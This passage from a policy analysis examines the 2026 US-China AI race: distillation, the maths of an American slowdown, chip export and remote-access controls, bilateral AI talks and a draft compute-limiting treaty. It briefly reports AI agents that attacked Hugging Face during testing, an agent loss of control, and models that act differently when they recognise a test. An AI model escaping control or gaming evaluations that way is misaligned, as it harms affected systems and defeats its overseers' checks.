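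Estimates of China's lag in 2026 vary. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported in July that Britain's AI Security Institute put the lag of Chinese open-weight models on cyber tasks at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. By late November the gap seemed to be widening. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave the best American model 65 points on a widely used index and the best Chinese one 47, and reported that the lag might grow to nine months as chips became harder to get and distillation harder to do.

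Other comparisons suggest almost no gap. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) put the difference between the best models at 2.7%. But a small difference in scores can represent months of work. OpenAI's best models of April and December 2025, for example, are less than 4% apart on Epoch's scale.

### Following cheaply

ChinaTalk prefers to call what the Chinese laboratories do "drafting", after cyclists who save effort by riding close behind the leader. Distillation is one form of drafting. Followers can also wait for the previous generation of training data and practice tasks to become cheap, read about methods that American laboratories have already shown to work, hire people who know those methods, or steal.

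Distillation lets a follower train on a leading model's successful answers and skip most of the failures. This saves compute, because American companies spend more than half of theirs on the trial and error of reinforcement learning, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

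Chinese companies do this to American models on a large scale. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) described reported campaigns that together used 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges. Anthropic said in September that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

The least certain number in the estimate is how much time all this saves a follower. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examined what happened when DeepSeek trained smaller models on the output of R1, its reasoning model. This distillation reduced the compute needed several-fold on a test of hard science questions and a hundredfold or more on a mathematics test. The smallest copy scored 84% in mathematics, compared with 97% for R1, but only 34% in science, compared with 72%. From this and other patchy evidence, Epoch tentatively guesses that distillation makes a follower's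 compute go several times further, though not ten times. At 3.25 months per doubling, a twofold saving in compute equals about three months and an eightfold saving about ten. The Institute for Progress's figure of 6.5 months is in the middle of this very wide range.

In its article, Epoch is more confident that copying cannot put a follower ahead. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, apparently agrees. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he forbade his AI researchers to distil other companies' models, reportedly telling them that they could keep closing the gap that way but would find it hard to surpass Claude. He may also have wanted to avoid trouble with the US government.

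### Limits on compute or automated research

One way to slow down is to limit American developers' compute or their use of AI systems to do research. ChinaTalk expects this to shrink the American lead considerably but not eliminate it, because each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so losing some compute sets developers back less than one might expect.

The table applies the formula to three cases, only as an illustration. The last two columns differ because the estimate does not settle how distillation would work if the lead were shorter. Distillation might always let the follower recover half of the lead that compute provides, or it might always be equivalent to having four times as many chips, until the follower catches up.

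| Compute American developers keep | Their advantage | American progress set back by | Lead if distillation wins back half | Lead if distillation is worth four times the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 times | 0 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 times | 3.25 months | 4.9 months | 3.25 months |
| A quarter | 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.25 months | None |

Halving American compute therefore leaves the United States ahead in either case, which supports ChinaTalk's argument, but cutting it by three quarters may not. The table also shows that the smaller cut takes little from the American lead because it does little to slow progress. It sets American progress back once, by about three months, and capabilities then keep growing if everyone's compute grows as before. A law that stopped American compute from growing would slow progress much more, but the United States would lose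 its lead as Chinese developers bought more chips.

The effect of a slowdown would also depend on who uses the chips that American developers give up. Chinese companies already rent American chips in Malaysia and Singapore. If they could rent the spare ones too, the American advantage would shrink both because American developers had less compute and because Chinese companies had more. Limits on compute at home would therefore need to come with rules about who may rent the spare chips.

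The effect of a limit on automated research is harder to quantify. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find good evidence that AI is taking over AI research, but think it less clear how much this will speed up progress in capabilities. If the speedup is small, a limit would do little to slow progress, and the United States would lose little by adopting one. If it is large, a limit would slow progress considerably, but American developers would be giving up their most valuable advantage.

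### Holding back new models

Developers could instead keep building at full speed and test each model for longer before releasing it. According to ChinaTalk, American regulation is moving toward this approach. Delaying a release also slows Chinese laboratories, because they cannot train on a model's answers until they can use it.

Suppose American companies now hold their models for an average of two months before release, and the public gap is seven months, so the real lead is nine months. Suppose they then start to hold models for eight months. The table shows two extremes, again as an illustration.

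| | Lead among public models | Lead inside the laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Before the delay | 7 months | 9 months |
| After it, if Chinese progress does not suffer | 1 month | 9 months |
| After it, if Chinese laboratories lose six months | 7 months | 15 months |

The lead inside the laboratories does not shrink in either case, because American research has not slowed. In practice it would probably grow, but to less than 15 months, since Chinese developers could fall back on their own chips and ideas. The public lead, however, could almost vanish. Customers and members of Congress would see Chinese models catching up, and Congress might conclude that the delay was making the United States lose the race, even if the lead inside the laboratories had grown.

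American companies would lose some sales. Chinese models are often cheaper, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that a good enough model at a low price may suit many businesses better than the best one. ChinaTalk argues that the lost revenue would not necessarily go to Chinese laboratories. The six largest Chinese AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

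The more serious safety problem with delaying a model's release is that companies keep increasing capabilities in private, so ChinaTalk does not count a delay as pacing. A longer wait would give testers time to find dangerous behaviour before the public could use a model, and give the owners of other software time to fix its flaws. But it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the agents that carried it out. And by the time the public saw a model, the company might already have used it to build a much more powerful successor.

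### Why Chinese developers might not slow down

Chinese laboratories may owe more of their progress to their own ideas than the estimate implies. In written testimony to a House committee, Chan argued that distillation does not fully explain that progress, and pointed to original work that American researchers recognise. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute that OpenAI used for o1, an earlier reasoning model, although its figure for o1 is speculative. Both Epoch and ChinaTalk doubt that this gives Chinese laboratories a lasting advantage. Laboratories with more compute can run more experiments, pay more for talent, and copy whatever Chinese laboratories publish.

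They are probably right about who innovates faster, but the objection does not depend on the Chinese being faster. The gap is about six months shorter than the compute suggests. If Chinese ingenuity explains half of that difference and distillation explains the other half, Chinese developers would be about 10 months behind without American models, instead of 13.

Chinese developers could also pool their chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that the relevant measure is the compute in a single project, and describes a scenario in which China gathers much of its compute into one national effort while American compute remains scattered. If this gave the leading Chinese project four times the chips it has now, the project would gain as much as the Institute for Progress thinks distillation provides, and an American slowdown would not reduce that gain.

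According to ChinaTalk, Chinese models are closest to American ones in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software largely by itself, so the average gap may overstate the American lead in this skill. In one of the campaigns that Anthropic exposed, the Chinese company MiniMax collected about 13 million exchanges, mostly on agentic coding. American developers can hide a model's reasoning, but customers still see which files it edits and which tests it runs, and anyone can check whether the finished code works. Gradient Flow disagrees with ChinaTalk and describes the American advantage in coding agents as large and not closing, but the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached the top of a well-known coding leaderboard in July. If ChinaTalk is right, the American lead is shortest in the skill that developers need to automate AI research and that attackers need to break into computers.

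American companies are trying to stop distillation altogether. Anthropic says its early results show distillers collecting 90 to 99% less data, though it expects them to find ways around its defences. If the defences hold, Chinese developers will fall further behind, and the United States can slow down for longer without losing its lead. But Chinese developers will also stop depending on American models, so an American slowdown will no longer slow them.

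### A lead measured in a faster year

A seven-month gap means that the follower is now where the leader was seven months ago. As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the follower may need a different amount of time to reach the leader's present level. The two times are the same only if progress continues at a constant speed. If a follower nine months behind doubles its speed by using AI in its research, and the leader stands still, the follower catches up in four and a half months.

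Automated research would normally speed up the leader as well as its followers. Epoch expects it to widen the gap, if anything, because the companies with the most compute can run more copies of better models. A slowdown that restricted automated research only in the United States would have the opposite effect. Chinese companies would still need models good enough to automate research, and the chips to run them, but they may not have to wait long. MiniMax already claims that one of its models helped to train itself, according to CNAS (2026).

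### If one American company carries on

All these estimates treat the United States as a single decision-maker. But a voluntary slowdown would work only if all five leading American developers kept to it. If one did not, it would soon have the most advanced models, and Chinese laboratories could follow it as easily as they follow the present leaders. The other four would have lost their positions without slowing anyone else.

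A federal law could prevent that, but it would have to cover publication as well as training. An American company that obeyed a limit on compute and then released its weights would give Chinese developers more help than distillation does. Rules that require only disclosure and testing are much less of a burden. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* calls the safety rules under discussion in 2025 relatively cheap for big companies. That is plausible, but those rules would not have slowed anyone much.

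### How much time the lead buys

China could be 13 months behind the United States and still advance as quickly. The Institute for Progress estimates that if China had to rely on its own chips, it would be further behind but would advance as fast as the United States does now, provided its compute kept growing at the same rate. If an American slowdown used up the lead, returning to the current pace would therefore not restore it.

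Return to the American developers who halve their pace, and measure progress in months at the present speed. After t months they have made t/2 months of progress. If Chinese progress does not depend on theirs at all, China starts seven months behind and draws level when

t − 7 = t/2, that is, after 14 months

If Chinese developers need American models for anything better than they could build alone, they stay behind until their own work catches up. That work starts 13 months behind, so they draw level when

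t − 13 = t/2, that is, after 26 months

This calculation is simplified, and the truth probably lies between the two cases, because a Chinese laboratory that has already learned from American models has an advantage over one that never did. By the time China catches up, American developers are seven months behind their old schedule in the first case and 13 months behind in the second. They can then return to full speed or let China lead. With these figures, slowing alone would therefore delay any given capability by seven to 13 months.

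That is a useful amount of time. Amodei thought that one or two more years of safety research would greatly reduce the risk, and the top of this range is about one year. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter, thinks that the United States and its allies could secure a longer lead, of 12 to 24 months, if they stopped distillation and the evasion of chip controls.

American politicians may never agree that the lead is long enough to slow down, however much it grows. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that she asked people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before slowing down how far ahead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. She argues that they worry about Chinese strengths that hardly affect the frontier, such as abundant electricity, even though a shortage of advanced chips and memory holds China back.

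The estimate supports a limited slowdown by the leader, and ChinaTalk is right that the usual objection exaggerates the drawbacks. The estimate is much weaker evidence that China would develop AI at a safe pace. If Chinese developers slowed down because they had fewer American models to copy, they would have no more safety research than before, and most would still publish their weights. If developers 13 months behind the American frontier are already moving too fast for anyone to control what they build, the United States could slow down, keep its lead, and still face the danger about a year later.

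## The United States and China in 2026: controls, refusals and talks

Even if the United States can safely slow down alone, doing so would not make Chinese development safe. Washington can try to restrain Chinese developers by agreement, or it can deny them chips. In 2026 the Trump administration tightened its controls on chips, refused to limit American companies, and opened talks with Beijing about AI accidents and military uses of AI.

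### Why Washington refused to pause

Three days after Amodei published his first essay on pacing, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China. He added that AI companies could regulate themselves. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary and the administration's lead official on China, said that laboratories should be accountable for what they create, but that it was important to stay ahead of China. Qi reports both men's remarks, citing Reuters. War on the Rocks (2026) quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

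Trump has also said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He calls it "almost completely good", with "some bad elements". But after meeting Xi Jinping in November, he said they both wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. These statements are consistent only if Trump wants rules against some uses of AI but none on how fast companies develop it.

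Some members of Congress disagree with him. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, wants Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban superintelligence.

Johnson's reason counts against stopping alone, but not against a conditional offer, because if China refused, American developers could carry on and would have lost nothing. Bessent's reason also counts against any mutual pause that would not preserve the American lead. On 20 November he told CNBC that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

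### How the chip controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, runs the American export controls. A seller needs a licence from BIS to send an advanced AI chip to China, or to a company anywhere whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The controls also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

BIS rates chips by total processing performance, or TPP. This is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its rating is

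990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The best chip that Chinese customers can buy with a licence is Nvidia's H200, from the same Hopper generation as the H100, but few have wanted it. Bessent attributed the "paucity of orders" to China's efforts to develop its own chips. Nvidia's interim chief executive said on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*.

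### Renting chips abroad

Until recently, a Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could rent them. In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS did not say whether the rule covered a data centre in Malaysia that kept the chips and rented their computing power to others. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

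A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026 to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions, according to BIS (2026). A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre abroad will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP. The rule also covers companies from about twenty other restricted countries, including Russia and Iran. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch figure cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). OpenAI had more than two thousand times that much computing power at the end of 2025.

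Suppliers must keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers. If the data centre will not provide this information, the supplier must treat the refusal as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that data centres abroad already renting this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence too, unless they are for an American company, in which case the seller must report every month which chips it sent, how many, and to whom.

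A Chinese company could try to stay under the limit by renting a few hundred chips from each of many data centres, because the rule counts chips at different sites together only if the sites share resources or work. The rented chips would be good enough for serving customers or running many small experiments, but of little use for a frontier training run, in which thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly.

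The new rule also repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which sorted countries into tiers and would have controlled exports of model weights. The government never enforced the Diffusion Rule.

BIS may have to defend the new rule in court. It now maintains that the 2023 rule had prohibited renting out computing power all along, but it used to advise that such rentals were not exports, and it supported a bill that would have given it authority over them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes BIS's earlier position and points to signs of a dispute inside the government, because the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule for BIS.

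### How much the new rule could slow China

The Institute for Progress had forecast that nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from foreign rentals by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. If the rule eliminated the rented third, the American advantage in compute would grow by half. At 3.25 months for each doubling, the rate implied by the Institute's own figures, the American lead would grow by

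3.25 × log₂(1.5) ≈ 1.9 months

Ending the smuggling too would bring the gain to about 2.4 months. The real gain would be smaller, because some rentals would continue under licence or below the threshold, and Chinese chips would replace some of the rest. So the rule might extend the lead from about seven months to nine.

The rule could also make an American slowdown easier, because Chinese companies would find it harder to rent the chips that American developers gave up.

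### What Chinese officials say

On 14 September, the Chinese Foreign Ministry responded to the American calls for a slowdown. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that all parties should promote the open and inclusive development of AI, and that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance. He rejected the American warnings and the rivalry he saw behind them, but did not rule out a limit that applied to both countries.

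Chinese officials have been more direct about export controls. On 17 November Guo called them "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said they went against what the two countries had agreed. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures without naming any.

China's proposals are about who should make the rules and who should have access to the technology. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposed efforts to obstruct other countries' AI development, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. On 28 September 2026 Guo repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel for AI governance, as Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports. He added that China was willing to talk directly with the United States.

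Negotiating a limit on frontier AI at the United Nations would be slow, because very few members build frontier models and many of the others would ask for access to the technology in return for their support. But the United States and China, which build most of these models, could first agree on a limit between themselves, and Guo's remarks are compatible with that.

### What commentators in state media add

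The charge that Americans want everyone else to slow down while they keep going comes from commentators. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, made it in Global Times and predicted that no company would slow down. Li Yong, a researcher at a Chinese trade association, told the same newspaper that talk of runaway AI was a face-saving excuse for American companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead. Global Times presented American officials who reject a moratorium and executives who want a slowdown as two parts of one effort to contain China.

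Such articles are evidence of what the Chinese state is content for people to read, but they do not commit it to anything. A foreign government that mistook Ma's view for Beijing's answer might give up on an offer before anyone had made it to Beijing. The distinction between a commentator's view and the government's is less clear for Zhou Mi, who works at a research academy under the Commerce Ministry. He told Global Times that the United States always assumes others will do to it what it would do to them. When he told The Straits Times in November that China was being patient about the new chip rule but had "many options", he may not have been speaking only for himself.

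Ma's prediction now looks slightly too strong, because American companies have since paused, but only for between 11 days and a few weeks.

### Whether China would sign and then cheat

Many in Washington suspect that Beijing would sign a limit on AI and then break it in secret. This is a much better objection to a conditional offer than Johnson's, because if China accepted and cheated, American developers would slow down while Chinese ones caught up. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly enlarged its biological weapons programme.

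People who smuggle chips into China break American rules that China never accepted, so smuggling is better evidence that chips are hard to track than that Beijing breaks its promises. China has kept some recent bargains. On 24 November it extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, metals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. A Chinese airline also ordered 50 Boeing jets, which helped to fulfil a pledge from a summit in May. These deals are weak evidence of how China would treat a limit that others could not check, because anyone can see whether minerals and aeroplanes change hands.

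Beijing has the same complaint about Washington. The Commerce Ministry said the November chip rule violated understandings between the two presidents. An American might answer that a rule against evasion does not break a truce, but sceptics on each side now have a recent example to cite against trusting the other. An agreement on frontier AI would therefore have to rely on inspection from the start.

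### The September summit and its two accounts

The year's first official talks on AI took place within trade negotiations. In September Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York, where the American side proposed a way for the countries to notify each other of dangerous AI incidents. The Chinese Commerce Ministry called this round of trade talks the countries' first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two presidents agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents.

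The governments gave different accounts of what the presidents had agreed. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's claim that both sides would now refer to AI as "super intelligence" or "SI", Trump's preferred term. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, used "AI" throughout.

| | American account | Chinese account |
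|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | Dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Purpose | To discuss the risks and benefits of SI | To discuss the risks and benefits of AI and jointly prevent its misuse |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Incidents | A channel for SI incidents | A channel for AI-related incidents |
| Human control | Not among the listed results | AI must stay under human control |

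Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, including models already on sale, but most people who want to ban superintelligence mean systems far more capable than any human. A promise by the United States and China to control "super intelligence" could therefore refer to either.

They left more important matters open. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, public statements still left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

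Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese state-media account that often hints at official thinking, proposed in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What China and the US will discuss in November's AI dialogue") that the two countries first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They should then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen to a side that fails to report. The last point goes beyond what either government has announced, because a penalty would make reporting obligatory rather than voluntary.

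### From Bessent's speech to Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to use the next talks to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in command, and to set up a direct line for warnings about serious incidents. He also spoke of reconciling competition with the responsibilities of leadership. He did not propose any limit on what either side could build.

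BIS released its rule on rented chips less than a week later. The rule came into force on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Trump met Xi in Shenzhen the same day, and the meeting was still warm. Xi broke with decades of precedent by greeting Trump at the airport, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, and the two countries promised to cooperate more on AI.

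Bessent announced the most specific result on television the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". According to VOA, no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports only that Xi wanted the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, a broader position that does not mention military decisions.

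Bessent himself also gave a different version in the same interview, saying that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The first wording would apply to an automatic gun that shoots down incoming missiles, which may have to fire before anyone can react, but the second probably would not. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* points out that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it. Monitoring would be very hard because an officer who approves every recommendation from a machine is still involved in the decision, and a foreign observer could not tell how much thought he gave it.

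The understanding resembles one from November 2024, when the two countries affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The 2024 understanding was easier to accept because neither side wanted a machine to start a nuclear war. Conventional forces gain more from automation, because a side can act faster if its machines choose targets without waiting for people. If the new understanding does cover conventional operations, both militaries would have to give up some of that speed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army has sought such speed. He thinks commanders under pressure will come to rely on machines unless the two sides clearly define which decisions are reserved for humans.

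### The exchange planned for 27 November

The next round of the AI dialogue was due before the end of November. *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("The China-US AI dialogue takes the stage"), from the Taiwanese news site UDN, gave the date as 27 November and reported that the two sides had been working out the agenda and participants. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next?"), a commentary published on 24 November by the Chinese business outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri suggested that the governments discuss what developers must do before they release a system. It remains unconfirmed whether officials met on 27 November or what they agreed if they did.

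Expectations for the talks were modest. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports on an October discussion at the Brookings Institution, where Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said it would be a good result to turn the talks into a regular, structured dialogue. He said another would be a way to communicate about incidents that cross borders or might do so. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought both were feasible. He suggested starting with limited information about incidents, some of it already public, before negotiating what each side must disclose.

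### Why this is not arms control

A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a hotline or a notice of incidents, that reduces misunderstanding without limiting weapons. War on the Rocks counts the AI dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures because they would not slow either country's AI development or change the balance between the two countries, and they have no means of verification or enforcement. The human-control understanding is a little closer to arms control because it forbids something, but nobody can check compliance.

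The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and used it during the Middle Eastern wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1972 they agreed on rules to prevent dangerous incidents between their navies. Neither side had to trust the other's intentions, because an accidental war would have hurt both. Rivals could cooperate to prevent some AI incidents for the same reason. War on the Rocks mentions a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly started a war between the United States and China in the spring of 2026, during American military operations against Iran.

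An incident channel works best for accidents that the other side could mistake for an attack. Suppose agents like those that attacked Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese ministry. Let p be the chance that Beijing takes the accident for a deliberate attack and retaliates, H the harm from retaliation, and D the cost to Washington of admitting that an American company lost control of its agents. A warning is worthwhile if

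pH > D

If H is 100 and D is 2, Washington should warn Beijing as soon as p exceeds 2%. But if the agents never leave the laboratory, p is zero, and Washington has no selfish reason to report the accident. Such accidents could matter just as much for judging whether development is moving too fast. A government that wanted to hear about them would need inspectors, or a rule with penalties like the one Yuyuan Tantian suggested.

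Channels also tend to fail when relations are worst. Beijing suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and agreed to restore it only in November 2023, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. The two militaries have been talking again. Their working group on crisis communication met for the fourth time on 2 and 3 November 2026, and their naval officers met in Shanghai later that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

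Some experts think the two countries can manage only confidence-building for now. James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said at Brookings that arms control was not yet a suitable framework because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data they need to negotiate. He preferred standards and guidelines. According to War on the Rocks, governments are also reluctant to limit a technology whose military value they cannot yet judge.

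Although these are good reasons to expect no treaty soon, they are a weaker case against seeking one. Governments could use the dialogue to gather the data that Lewis finds missing. Sheehan suggested that specialists could exchange methods for testing whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, and for building enclosures that it cannot escape. Arms control and confidence-building have advanced together before. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their naval agreement in the same week of May 1972 as their first treaty on strategic missiles, although by then each could count the other's missile silos from satellites.

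### Do one-sided controls make an agreement harder?

One argument against the controls is that Chinese officials are more likely to see an American proposal for a joint slowdown as an attempt to contain China if Washington has just cut off Chinese companies' access to chips. Amodei invited that interpretation when he put tighter controls in the same plan as pacing. The controls also encourage China to replace American chips with its own. If it succeeds, American suppliers will know less about how much compute Chinese developers have, and a limit on both countries will be harder to verify.

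But controls also change what each side can expect from a race. Suppose again that winning is worth 10 and losing 0, and that an agreement that preserves the present order is worth 6 to the United States and 4 to China. Suppose also that the controls cut China's chance of winning from 45% to 30%. The table compares what racing and the agreement are worth to each side. The lower two rows add the 15% chance of a loss of control, counted as −15.

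| | China: race | China: agree | United States: race | United States: agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No danger, before controls | 4.5 | 4 | 5.5 | 6 |
| No danger, after controls | 3.0 | 4 | 7.0 | 6 |
| 15% danger, before controls | 1.6 | 4 | 2.4 | 6 |
| 15% danger, after controls | 0.3 | 4 | 3.7 | 6 |

If neither side sees any danger, the controls give China a reason to sign and the United States a reason to refuse. Russia was in China's position in 1899, when it proposed a freeze because it was falling behind. If both sides see the danger, both should sign with or without the controls. In this example the controls never produce an agreement by themselves, and the two governments' beliefs about the danger matter more. The numbers are invented, but the conflict in the first two rows would arise with any controls that work, because lowering China's chance of winning raises America's.

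The controls could still help by giving Washington something to trade. In 1921, Hughes could ask Japan to scrap battleships because he had American ones to scrap in return. An American president could offer to relax the chip controls if China accepted inspected limits on frontier training. China can bargain with its minerals. So far, the two governments have bargained over chips and minerals mainly as part of their trade truce. If Washington relaxes its controls in exchange for aircraft orders or metals, it will have less to offer for restraint in AI.

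Chips are also awkward to trade for a limit on AI, because China could use them to break out of the agreement. Rented computing power would be safer to offer, since the machines would stay outside China, in data centres that inspectors could visit and whose owners could cut off a customer that cheated. The November rule leaves room for such an exchange because BIS considers each licence individually. It could allow rentals to Chinese developers that open their large training runs to inspection, provided that American developers do the same. Bessent showed no interest in relaxing the rule when he discussed it on 20 November. He said that the proper restrictions would be in place and that remote access had been curtailed.

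## Draft agreements to limit frontier AI, and whether they could hold

Researchers outside government have drafted a treaty that would slow frontier AI development in the United States and China, which nothing the two governments discussed in 2026 would do. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the two countries lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI. They concede that neither government is worried enough to sign today and call the numbers in their draft best guesses.

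### What the two governments would give up

The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations in a training run.

| Operations in the run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report, and approval by inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ | Complete ban |
| More than 10²³ spent on further training of an older model | Complete ban |

DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban's threshold is below what was used to train models already in public use in 2025. Scher and colleagues compare this with the Washington treaty, under which navies scrapped ships they already had. Companies, however, could keep running all their existing models, including those the ban would stop anyone from training again.

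The drafters list the loss of the American technological lead as a drawback of their plan. Part of that lead would survive, because American companies would keep their better models and Chinese developers could no longer lawfully train new ones to match. China would therefore have reason to ask for a later starting date, and developers everywhere would hurry to finish large training runs before the agreement took effect.

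For a run between the two thresholds, the developer would have to show inspectors all of its training code and data. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. A technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities, and could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

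The same limits would apply in America and China, so neither would be asking the other to stop while continuing itself. Other countries would have less say, because America and China would at first be the only members of an Executive Council that could amend the agreement without anyone else's consent.

### Finding the chips

Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, governments would have to find every group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would put these chips in declared data centres, register them, and update the register every 90 days. Companies would still own their chips, though the owner of a small group might have to move it into a larger data centre and use it remotely. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so that owners couldn't write off working chips as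 scrap.

The limit of 16 follows from the training thresholds. Using 8-bit numbers, an H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job gets about half of that. Sixteen of them would reach the banned level after

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two years

The table extends this to larger groups. The power figures are based on an assumed 1.1 kilowatts per H100, derived from Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI. The last column gives the drafters' view of how hard each group would be to find.

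| H100s | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Finding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 kilowatts | 2 years | Very difficult |
| 100 | 110 kilowatts | 4 months | Difficult |
| 1,000 | 1.1 megawatts | 12 days | Uncertain |
| 10,000 | 11 megawatts | 28 hours | Probably easy |
| 100,000 | 110 megawatts | 3 hours | Easy |

Power use reveals the largest sites, but a group of 100 chips uses no more power than about 90 American homes. To find small groups, the authorities would need sales records, interviews with the technicians who build data centres, and informers. Someone with a thousand hidden chips could violate the agreement in under two weeks, but would need more than three years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

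New chips are easier to track. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and ASML in the Netherlands makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors would track each AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), one of the drafters, also thinks that tracking new chips is much easier than finding those already sold, but he warns that smuggled chips may leave no records. China is also building its own supply chain, which foreigners could monitor only with Beijing's cooperation.

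### What inspectors could see

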